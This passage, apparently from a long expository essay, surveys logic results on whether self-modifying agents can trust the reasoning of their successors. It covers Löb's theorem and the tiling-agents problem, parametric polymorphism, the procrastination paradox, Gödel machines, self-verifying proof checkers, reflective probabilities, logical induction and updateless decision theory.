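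Changing a rule of inference can also save work. The rule that lets an agent infer A once it has proved □A adds no theorems to PA if PA is sound. But in 1971 Rohit Parikh found sentences A for which PA has a much shorter proof of □A than of A, as Buss describes in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*. An agent with this rule could infer A from the short proof of □A. The rule is dangerous if the agent's axioms are unsound. For example, an agent that had accepted ¬Con(PA) could use it to infer 0 = 1.

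Parikh also showed that a bounded agent can sometimes use an inconsistent theory safely. He added a predicate F to a version of PA, where F(x) means that x is a feasible number, one that somebody could actually count to. The new axioms include:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- θ is not feasible, where θ is some particular enormous number.

Parikh studied a theory that adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) a predicate F, meaning "is a feasible number". Its axioms say that 0 is feasible, that n + 1 is feasible whenever n is, and that some very large number θ is not. The theory is inconsistent, because one can count from 0 to θ and conclude that θ is feasible. PA's induction axioms do not apply to F, so they cannot be used to prove directly that every number is feasible. Parikh proved that if a proof in this theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion does not mention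 F, then PA alone proves that conclusion. An agent that kept its proofs this short would therefore reach no false conclusions about arithmetic, assuming that PA is sound.

This protection comes from Parikh's theorem about these particular axioms. A lack of short contradictions would not be enough, as the example of ¬Con(PA) shows.

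## Can an agent prove that its successor's reasoning can be trusted?

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a replacement has to decide whether the new version will act well. In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only after finding a proof, in a fixed theory T, that the action serves its goal. Building a successor is an action, so it needs a proof too. If the agent approves successors of its own design, and they approve theirs, the design *tiles*, like identical tiles covering a floor.

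The parent usually can't predict what its successor will do, because a successor worth building will find plans the parent hasn't thought of. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* discusses how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Such an agent has to prove something about every action the successor might take, using only what it knows about the successor's design.

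### The Löbian obstacle

Let Safe(b) be the statement that if the successor takes action b, the goal is served. Suppose the successor also uses T and acts only on proofs.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that, for every b, the successor takes b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove that, for every b, the successor takes b only if Safe(b) is true.
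3. To get from the first statement to the second, the parent needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only for actions that it already proves safe.

The parent can't rule out a disastrous action b by proving that the successor will never take it. The successor doesn't take b because T has no proof of Safe(b), and a theory that proves that some sentence has no proof also proves its own consistency. The parent therefore faces the *Löbian obstacle*, which means it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though the parent would act on the same proofs if it found them itself.

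One tempting way around it is to let the agent act on a weaker condition. Call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable:

OK(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □OK(b).

This condition is far too weak. T proves □OK(b) → OK(b) for every action b, so by Löb's theorem it proves OK(b) for every b, including the disastrous actions. Henkin's sentence is provable for the same reason.

The obstacle applies to agents that require proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that agents reasoning with probabilities avoid it.

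### Successors with weaker axioms

The simplest repair is to give the successor weaker axioms. Let R(0) be PA, and let each R(n + 1) be R(n) together with uniform reflection for R(n). An agent that uses R(3) can approve a successor that uses R(2), because R(3) includes uniform reflection for R(2), the principle needed at step 3. That successor can approve one that uses R(1), which can approve one that uses R(0), and the series stops there.

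Starting from a stronger theory delays the end of the line of successors but doesn't prevent it. An agent could use the theory that combines all the finite stages, but its successor would need some particular R(n), and then only n more generations could follow. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line ends from any starting point in the hierarchy of theories that Turing and Feferman studied.

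The successors also lose theorems. For example, a Goodstein sequence starts with a number written using powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Most starting numbers lead to enormous values first, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence always reaches 0. PA proves this for each particular starting number but not for all of them at once. PA does prove that it has a proof for each number, so uniform reflection lets an agent using R(1) prove the general theorem, which its successor can't prove.

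### An endless series of theories

Let U(0), U(1), U(2) and so on be an endless series of theories that all contain PA, and let each U(n) also contain reflection for U(n + 1), so that an agent using U(n) can trust U(n + 1). If a program lists the series in the natural way, every theory in it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem does not obviously apply, because no theory is given reflection for itself. To prove the inconsistency, let F be the statement "every U(n) is inconsistent".

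1. Suppose PA proves F. Each U(n) contains PA, so it proves that U(n + 1) is inconsistent.
2. U(n) also has the axiom "if U(n + 1) proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It therefore proves 0 = 1.
3. PA can carry out this argument for all n at once, so PA proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a repaired series in which U(n) accepts what U(n + 1) proves only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of set theory. If ZF is consistent, every U(n) can prove that its own n meets this condition and can therefore trust the next theory. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, so step 2 no longer works.

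The repaired theories are consistent if ZF is. A contradiction in U(0) would have to come from its assumption that U(1) can be trusted, which could fail only because of U(1)'s same assumption about U(2), and so on forever. All the conditions would then be true, so ZF would be consistent. A theory slightly stronger than PA can prove this implication, so if U(0) did contain a contradiction, that theory could prove Con(ZF). ZF contains that theory, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

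However, each theory in the series falsely proves that ZF is inconsistent. The Löb argument above shows why, if we replace F with "every U(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent". Suppose PA proves this new F. Then U(n) proves that U(n + 1) proves that ZF is inconsistent. Within U(n), the assumption that ZF is consistent implies that what U(n + 1) proves is true, which contradicts the assumption, so U(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent can thus approve an endless line of equally strong successors, but only by believing something like ¬Con(PA).

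### The procrastination paradox

False beliefs of this kind are unavoidable in such a series. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, called the Procrastination Theorem after a paradox about a button. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, so none is true of the ordinary numbers.

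Suppose there is one agent for each day, forever, and the goal is for a button to be pressed at least once, on any day. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. If every agent trusts the next agent's proofs, today's agent can reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Since today's agent trusts such a proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed after today in either case, and does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

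*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to the series of logical systems, each of which proves the next one sound. A deadline would remove the problem, because the last agent would have no successor to rely on and would press the button. In the nonstandard models, an agent does press it, but on a "day" that comes after every ordinary one.

The paradox is a useful test because it catches repairs that allow too much trust. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that, in its model, simple approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from approving even obviously safe rewrites.

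### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, uses one theory for every generation and stays true of the ordinary numbers. It adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified number. The resulting theory, Tκ, has the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

These axioms can be shown by induction to be true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is n, then everything that Tκ proves about κ is true of n. This is exactly what the axioms require when κ is n + 1, since κ − 1 is then n. Löb's theorem does not make the theory inconsistent, because the axioms justify trust in Tκ's own proofs only if κ is positive, and Tκ can't prove that κ is positive.

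The agent in this example must prevent a disaster. At time t, it acts only if it proves that no disaster will happen up to time t + κ. Its successor starts at time t + 1 and will act only on a proof that covers the time up to t + 1 + κ. When the parent relies on that proof, it has to replace κ with κ − 1, so it can conclude only that there will be no disaster up to t + 1 + (κ − 1). This equals t + κ, which is all the parent needs. For example, if κ is 10, a parent at time 0 needs safety up to time 10. Its successor's proof covers the time up to 11, and the parent loses one step by trusting it, so it can still conclude that there will be no disaster up to time 10.

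If κ is 0, the parent can't use the successor's proofs, but it only has to show that its own action causes no immediate disaster. We know from outside the system that the theory is true for every value of κ, so there will never be a disaster.

Parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. An agent could put off pressing the button only if it concluded, without any condition on κ, that someone will press it, and it can't conclude this because it can't rule out that κ is 0. It remains unclear what an agent's beliefs about κ would mean, since nothing in its environment corresponds to that number.

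### Assertible but not necessarily true

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an agent that keeps its axioms but can act on a claim weaker than truth. Weaver begins with a machine that may take some action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can't infer A from this report. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

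We could let the machine act on □A as well as on A, but this would not cover every case. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either part. It might also know that it can prove A(n) for each number n without being able to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

Weaver instead adds a predicate W, where W(A) means that A is *assertible* (has a perfect rational justification). His axioms include A → W(A), because someone who has a justification for A can recognize it as one. Under these axioms, W also distributes over "and", "or" and "for all", and anything that follows from assertible statements by modus ponens is assertible. He leaves out W(A) → A, since accepting it would mean accepting every justification as sound, including ones that use the principle itself. For similar reasons, he does not assume "B or not B" for sentences B that contain W.

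These omissions keep the liar sentence from producing a contradiction. Let L be equivalent to ¬W(L). If L were true, it would be assertible, by the first axiom, and also not assertible, so the system proves ¬L. The argument stops there because the system lacks W(L) → L. With that principle, it could infer ¬W(L) from ¬L, and since ¬W(L) is equivalent to L, it would reach a contradiction.

Weaver also adds an axiom stating that the system's other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, because it can show that each line of any proof is assertible if the earlier lines are. Finally, he changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, W(A) does too. The assistant's report that A is provable now gives the machine W(A), so it can act. If the machine proves "A or □A", it gets "W(A) or W(A)", which also lets it act.

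This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the machine never concludes that provable sentences are true. We have reason to think its actions will be justified because of a theorem that if the original arithmetical theory is sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence A, the extended system never proves A, W(A), W(W(A)), and so on. Consistency is not enough, since Weaver shows that if we start from PA + ¬Con(PA), the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It follows that every arithmetical sentence is assertible, so the machine could take any action that an arithmetical sentence permits. Whoever gives the machine Weaver's rule is therefore relying on the soundness of its axioms, which the machine can't prove.

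Weaver explains that delegating to a successor is harder than using an assistant. A machine that receives an assistant's report has to accept only one judgement about one sentence, but to let a successor act, it has to accept in advance every judgement the successor might make. He suggests avoiding this problem by letting the successor think but not act, or by restricting which parts of its own code a machine can rewrite.

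For successors that do act, he offers a less conventional solution that uses constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each larger than the next by one. The first agent acts only if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that W is applied to the goal κ₁ times. The second agent uses κ₂, and so on. The first agent knows that its successor will act only on a proof, and that whatever the system proves is assertible. This adds one W to the successor's κ₂, for a total of κ₁, so the first agent can approve the successor.

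The system is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and we can choose suitable numbers for those. But no ordinary numbers fit all the constants at once, since they would have to decrease forever. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and thinks the problem, as currently posed, is unlikely to have a standard one. It is also unclear what we could conclude from the first agent's proof, because his soundness theorem covers any particular finite number of W's, and κ₁ does not stand for a particular finite number.

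### Would you like some chocolate?

The 2017 forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the question to a toy example. A program X must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y, whose code it can read, as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program that it accepts, every program that those accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. X can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

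A program that always takes chocolate and never accepts a successor is a winner, but it isn't very useful. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself is also a winner, but it would reject a copy with a trivial change. A program that accepts a successor Y when PA proves that Y is a winner rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

Critch's FairBot cooperates with its copy because of Löb's theorem, but a similar approach fails for accepting successors. Suppose X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, but it also accepts every loser. To see why, suppose PA proves the conditional for some Y. Then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, Y is a winner if X is. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the conditional for every Y.

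The post's solution counts generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X always takes chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either.

X accepts itself, since the condition is then trivial. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. We can show by induction that X is a winner. X can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Its successors therefore can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on. The earlier mistake doesn't recur, because if X accepts Y and can't lose in n steps, that alone implies only that Y can't lose in n − 1 steps, and Löb's theorem would need n.

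Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, uses the same example but changes what a program has to prove. Call a program good if it takes chocolate and if, whenever it accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is good:

good(X) ↔ X takes chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good(Y).

The definition refers to itself only inside the provability operator □, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a definition exists. Payor's program takes chocolate and accepts Y exactly when its theory proves good(Y). To accept itself, it has to prove the trivial statement that whenever good(Y) is provable, good(Y) is provable.

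A good program has to take chocolate as well as choose provably good successors, so this condition, unlike OK(b), is not true of everything. Payor shows that the program accepts the simpler program and every successor that the simpler program accepts. But it doesn't accept a program that looks for a proof that there is a proof of good(Y). To do so, it would have to prove that a proof exists whenever one provably exists. Payor describes the method as brittle and fitted to this problem, and points out that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

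Neither program proves that all its descendants will take chocolate. We can conclude that they will, but only if we assume the theory is sound. Both programs would do very badly with the unsound theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves that every sentence is provable in it, and therefore that all successors are provably good. Payor's program would then accept anything that provably takes chocolate, including programs that accept chocolate-refusers. The 2017 program would accept the same successors, because the theory would prove that the program itself loses in two steps.

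In the chocolate game, a line of successors that fails does so at a definite generation, when one of them refuses chocolate. If the goal were instead for someone to press a button eventually, failure would not happen at any particular generation, so counting the steps to failure would not help.

### The Gödel machine

A more ambitious design lets a machine rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The initial program in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) has two parts. One interacts with the environment using an ordinary problem-solving method, and the other searches for proofs that a rewrite would be useful.

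The machine's axioms, A, cover six subjects:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- the rewards for various inputs and the costs of computation and other actions
- what is known about the environment, which may involve chance
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols
- the machine's initial state, including its program
- the utility function, which is usually the total reward that it can expect over its remaining lifetime.

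By Kleene's recursion theorem, the machine can contain a complete description of its own software.

The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. These programs can add lines only by citing axioms, applying rules of inference, or recording the machine's observations of its own memory. They can also write a candidate program, called *switchprog*. The search stops when it has proved a *target theorem*, which states that switching to switchprog at a particular time will give higher utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search. If that time has not already passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to switchprog, which can overwrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher.

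Schmidhuber proves that, if A is consistent, any such rewrite is globally optimal. Leaving the software alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better has already taken later rewrites into account. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function. A consistent system could still include an axiom that overstates the reward for some action, and the machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. A guarantee about actual results therefore requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent.

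The machine can also rewrite the axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, it replaces or extends its original axioms with theorems that follow from them, which speeds up later proofs but doesn't let it prove anything new. It can also change its utility function if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. To adopt an axiom that does not follow from A, such as Con(A), the machine would have to prove from A that working with the new axiom gives higher utility.

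Because of incompleteness, the Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, it never proves a target theorem. He argues that this isn't a concern, because people can't do much either without proof that a change is useful. But people often make changes on other grounds, such as test results, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

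The Löbian obstacle can also arise when a rewrite leaves the axioms alone. Schmidhuber thinks that a rewrite that would double the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to prove worthwhile. However, a faster searcher may also trigger later rewrites sooner, and the machine has to compare the effects of those too. It knows that each of them will come with a proof in A, but A can't prove in general that its own proofs are correct. A machine with a known, finite lifetime needs to trust only proofs up to some fixed length, but showing that those proofs can be trusted may take longer than the machine has left.

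### Proof checkers that verify their replacements

Programmers have built real systems that approve stronger versions of themselves, in the narrower field of proof checking. Jared Davis developed one of them, Milawa, for his doctoral thesis of 2009. It starts with a small checker that accepts only proofs made of elementary steps. A user can write a new checker that accepts larger steps, and then use the current checker to prove that

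whenever the new checker accepts a proof of A, A also has a proof made of elementary steps.

Milawa then installs the new checker. Davis repeated this until he had eleven levels, the last of which can accept a whole argument by induction as a single step. The elementary proofs might be far too long to write down, but Milawa never has to produce them.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from verifying a new checker, because Milawa proves only that any formula the checker accepts has an elementary proof, not that the formula is true. To accept a formula A, Milawa then infers A from "A has an elementary proof". Like the rule for inferring A from □A, this step adds no theorems if the logic is sound. All eleven levels therefore prove the same theorems, and the later ones are only faster. If someone had added a false axiom that made the logic prove its own inconsistency, Milawa could have verified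 and installed a checker that accepts everything.

Davis and Magnus Myreen later removed much of the need to trust Milawa itself. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its core follow that logic. They combined this proof with a Lisp implementation verified down to its machine code to get a theorem that Milawa prints only true statements. Anyone who relies on this theorem has to trust HOL4, its logic, the formal description of the processor, and the physical computer.

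In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own core, which is about 400 lines of code implementing a higher-order logic. In such a logic, "for all" and "there is" can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. By Gödel's theorem, HOL Light can't prove that its full logic is consistent, so Harrison proved two related results. In the ordinary system, he proved the consistency of the logic without its axiom of infinity, which says that there are infinitely many objects. He then added an axiom that provides a collection large enough to contain a model of the full logic, and used this stronger system to prove that the full logic is consistent.

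The second proof requires trust in a stronger system than the one it verifies, much as a proof of Con(PA) in set theory does. It also requires trust that Harrison's model matches the real code, because the proof doesn't check this. His model left out the part of the core that introduces definitions. A faulty core could in principle accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Still, an ordinary programming mistake is more likely to make such a proof fail than succeed, so attempting one is a good way to find errors.

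In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL4 to implement the principle that agents need, "if A is provable, then A". They assumed a *large cardinal*, here a set much larger than any the logic can prove to exist. With this assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own logic and prove that every theorem of the logic is true in the model. For a given sentence A, their program then proves that A's truth in the model implies A. The result does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the proof uses the large cardinal, while the principle applies to proofs that do not use it.

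This principle would not cover a successor that also assumed the large cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar's extension, *model polymorphism*, therefore assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Roughly, a system that assumes n + 1 levels can trust proofs that assume n levels, and n stays unspecified, as κ does in parametric polymorphism. Anyone who relies on such a system has to trust HOL4 and the whole hierarchy, which is a much stronger assumption than the soundness of the logic the system started with.

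## Do probabilities let a reasoner trust itself?

The proof-seeking agents of the last section trust a successor completely or not at all. People usually trust each other, and their own later judgement, on weaker grounds than proof. A reasoner could do the same by giving each mathematical sentence A a probability, Pr(A), and choosing the action with the best expected result. Löb's theorem is about provability, so it does not directly limit such a reasoner. But if the reasoner's language can describe these probabilities, the diagonal lemma produces problematic sentences that refer to their own probabilities.

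### A sentence about its own probability

Let W be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(W) is below 30 percent", similar to an example in Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Suppose the reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly.

- If Pr(W) is below 30 percent, the reasoner is certain of that. It is then certain of W, so Pr(W) is 100 percent.
- If Pr(W) is 30 percent or more, the reasoner is certain of that too. It is then certain that W is false, so Pr(W) is 0.

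Both cases are contradictory, for much the same reason that Tarski's truth predicate is. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided the contradiction by letting the reasoner know its probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

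They did this work at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Under this principle, Pr(W) must be exactly 30 percent. If it were lower, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 30 percent, and the first case above would apply. If it were higher, the second case would apply. At exactly 30 percent, the reasoner is certain that Pr(W) lies between 29.99 and 30.01 percent, but it gives only a 30 percent probability to Pr(W) being below 30 percent.

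This last belief is odd. The reasoner gives a 30 percent probability to the claim that Pr(W) is below 30 percent, which would require a gap of at least 1/n for some positive integer n. Yet for every such n, it is certain that the gap is smaller than 1/n. PA + ¬Con(PA) has a similar flaw, since it proves that some number codes a contradiction in PA but also proves, for each specific number, that this number does not.

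### Why such probabilities exist

The probabilities also have to be *coherent*, meaning that theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and Pr(A) always equals Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B). Let T be a consistent theory, and add the symbol Pr to its language. To prove that some coherent assignment obeys the reflection principle, we look for one that describes itself correctly.

1. Take any coherent assignment p that is certain of T's axioms, and list all the true statements about it of the form "a < Pr(A) < b".
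2. Let f(p) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of T's axioms and of everything on the list. This set has at least one member. To get one, take a model of T, let the symbol Pr stand for p in it, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is true there.
3. Averaging two members of f(p) gives another member.
4. If p changes gradually, f(p) has no sudden jumps of the wrong kind. An open interval that contains p's value for A also contains the values of all assignments close enough to p, so nearby assignments share any given item on the list. This step would fail if the list gave exact values.
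5. Under these conditions, a fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some p belongs to f(p). That p is certain of every true statement on its own list, which is what the reflection principle requires.

The proof does not show how to find p, and if T contains PA, no program can compute p's values even roughly. Suppose a program could estimate every probability to within 10 percentage points, and answered "yes" to a sentence when its estimate was above 50 percent and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence T refutes. But it would be wrong about the sentence "the program answers no to this sentence", for the same reason that every gate for new axioms makes a mistake. This argument relies only on coherence, so it applies to any coherent reasoner that is certain of PA's theorems.

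Reflective probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considers a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) is below 10 percent", so that Pr(G) is 10 percent. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays $5. A is worth $9 on average, but some coherent, reflective assignments make the agent choose B. The agent is virtually certain that it will not choose A, so its beliefs about what would happen if it did are almost unconstrained. It may believe that G would then probably be true, which makes A look worse than B. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the post that the Löbian obstacle was unresolved, because nobody had yet shown how an agent would use the theory to modify itself.

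### A market in mathematical statements

A computable reasoner can't be coherent from the start but can become coherent over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in sentence A pays $1 if A is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The reasoner sets new prices every day.

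A separate *deductive process* publishes proved statements. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The time a trader spends on its strategy may grow each day, but only polynomially in n.

We value a trader's shares on day n under every assignment of true or false to sentences that fits the statements published so far and the basic laws of "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits the market.

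Traders' orders also have to be continuous functions of the prices, because of sentences like W. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought X at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would always profit. A trader whose orders vary continuously can't switch so abruptly. If it buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there is some price in between at which it does neither, and the reasoner can choose that price.

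Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor. They combine the possible traders into one, adding more of them each day, and have the reasoner set prices that leave the combined trader almost nothing to gain. The resulting algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

Many properties of logical inductors can be proved by describing a trader that would profit if the property failed. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem of PA each day. When the day's theorem is priced below 99 cents, a trader buys one share and waits for the deductive process to publish the theorem before buying again. It gains at least a cent each time and never risks more than a dollar. Against a logical inductor, the price can therefore be below 99 cents on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the prices of these theorems approach $1,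 often long before their proofs appear.

### Betting on consistency

The same argument applies to bounded consistency statements. If PA is consistent and f is any computable function, then for each n, PA proves that none of its proofs with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. A program can write this statement quickly because it can refer to f(n) by the program for f instead of writing out its digits. The inductor's price for the nth statement on day n therefore approaches $1. If f(n) is 2^(2^n), the statement for day 10 covers proofs of up to about 10^308 symbols. The theorem doesn't specify how many days it takes for the price to get close to $1.

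Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for every other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. An inductor given only PA's theorems therefore comes to assign high probability to set theory having no short contradictions, even if Pudlák is right that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements. But it becomes equally confident that PA + ¬Con(PA) has no short contradictions, because that theory is also consistent, even though its added axiom is false.

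Con(PA) itself is different, because its price settles strictly between $0 and $1. Assume that PA is sound, so that it proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. The price eventually settles, since if it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If it settled at $0, a trader could buy one share when the price first fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, spending less than $1 in total but accumulating an unlimited number of shares. PA never refutes Con(PA), so it would always remain possible that every share is worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. The price can't settle at $1 either, because a trader could exploit the market in the same way by buying shares in ¬Con(PA).

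The argument works even though nobody ever has to pay out on these shares, because exploitation depends on what a trader's shares could still be worth, given what the deductive process has published. It applies to every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, but the criterion does not specify where between 0 and 1 the sentence's price ends up.

PA proves, for one number after another, that the number does not code a contradiction, but the inductor never becomes certain that this holds for all numbers. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner's confidence in a general statement should approach certainty as it sees more instances confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can meet this requirement if its beliefs are also coherent in the limit. Jeroslow's theorem places a similar restriction on reasoners that accept or reject sentences outright.

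The trial-and-error agents discussed earlier permanently accept whichever of Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) comes first in their list. A logical inductor avoids that mistake because its probability for Con(PA) never converges to 0 or 1. That seems a more reasonable response to the evidence PA provides, but an agent that has to decide whether to adopt Con(PA) still needs some other basis for its decision.

### What the market takes as given

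A logical inductor revises its prices but cannot withdraw a statement that the deductive process has published. In this respect it is less flexible than Magari's systems, which can drop the candidate axioms on their list.

The agent can still consider new axioms without adopting them. The probability of A given Con(PA) is Pr(A and Con(PA)) divided by Pr(Con(PA)). Pr(Con(PA)) does not approach 0, so dividing by it causes no problems in the long run. These conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for PA + Con(PA). The probabilities conditional on ¬Con(PA) form an equally good logical inductor for PA + ¬Con(PA). By comparing the two, the agent can learn what each axiom would lead it to believe, but not which one is true.

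If the deductive process published ¬Con(PA), the price of Con(PA) would fall to 0 and no later theorem would raise it again. An inconsistent process does more damage. Once the published statements contradict each other by the basic laws of logic, no assignment of true and false to sentences fits them, so the definition of exploitation counts only the days before the contradiction. Every trader's gains over those finitely many days are limited, so no trader exploits the market, whatever the prices do afterwards.

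Logical inductors learn to recognize inconsistent theories, but the theorem that guarantees this assumes that the inductor's own deductive process is consistent. It therefore doesn't guarantee that an inductor would have any warning of a contradiction in the statements it relies on.

### Trusting later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove several theorems about the prices an inductor assigns to sentences about its own prices. These theorems hold up to errors that shrink to 0 over time, for sequences of sentences that an efficient program can generate.

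An inductor learns its current prices to within a small margin, which is a computable approximation to the reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues. If each day has its own version of W, "the price of this sentence today is below 30 cents", the prices of these sentences approach 30 cents.

The probability an inductor gives a sentence also approaches the probability it expects, on average, to give that sentence on a chosen later day. For example, an inductor that can't yet calculate a distant digit of π gives a probability of about 50 percent to the digit being odd. If it expects to have calculated the digit by the later day, it expects its probability then to be near either 0 or 100 percent, with both equally likely.

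The *self-trust* theorem is closer to what an agent needs to trust a successor. Roughly, conditional on its later price for A being above p, the inductor gives A a probability of at least about p. This is a probabilistic counterpart of "if A is provable, then A", and it also applies to sentences the inductor doesn't already believe.

Suppose A is 0 = 1 and p is 50 percent. If the inductor thought there was a substantial probability that it would later price 0 = 1 above 50 cents, self-trust would require it to give 0 = 1 itself a substantial probability. It doesn't give 0 = 1 a substantial probability, so it must be nearly certain that it won't later set such a price. Gödel's second theorem allows this because the inductor's confidence is approximate and concerns one later day at a time. Self-trust does not make the inductor certain that it will avoid the mistake on every later day.

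An inductor's self-trust covers only the later probabilities assigned by the same algorithm with the same deductive process, so it gives no reason to trust a successor that uses different axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their algorithm makes no decisions, uses its resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve.

### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

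Demski and colleagues add decision-making, using agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent uses its original probabilities, or *prior*, to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

For example, suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. An ordinary agent would therefore want to modify itself beforehand so that it pays on heads. A UDT agent pays without modifying itself.

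One version of UDT chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. It is easy to prove that this version never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it also never has to trust a later decision, because it has already made all of them. Demski and colleagues therefore prove a theorem about a version that chooses each response separately. Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would force a particular response to some other observation. The theorem makes five assumptions:

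- *Limited self-modification.* The modification changes the response to only one other observation, and the new response is not itself a modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Modifying itself is worth exactly as much as an action that looks the same from outside, if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. The world doesn't reward or punish rewriting as such.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* Take the pair of responses, one now and one to the other observation, that the agent rates highest. If it assumes only that its other response will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it still expects to do at least as well as it would with that pair.
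- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the other response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose its other response by UDT, though it needn't know which response that will be.

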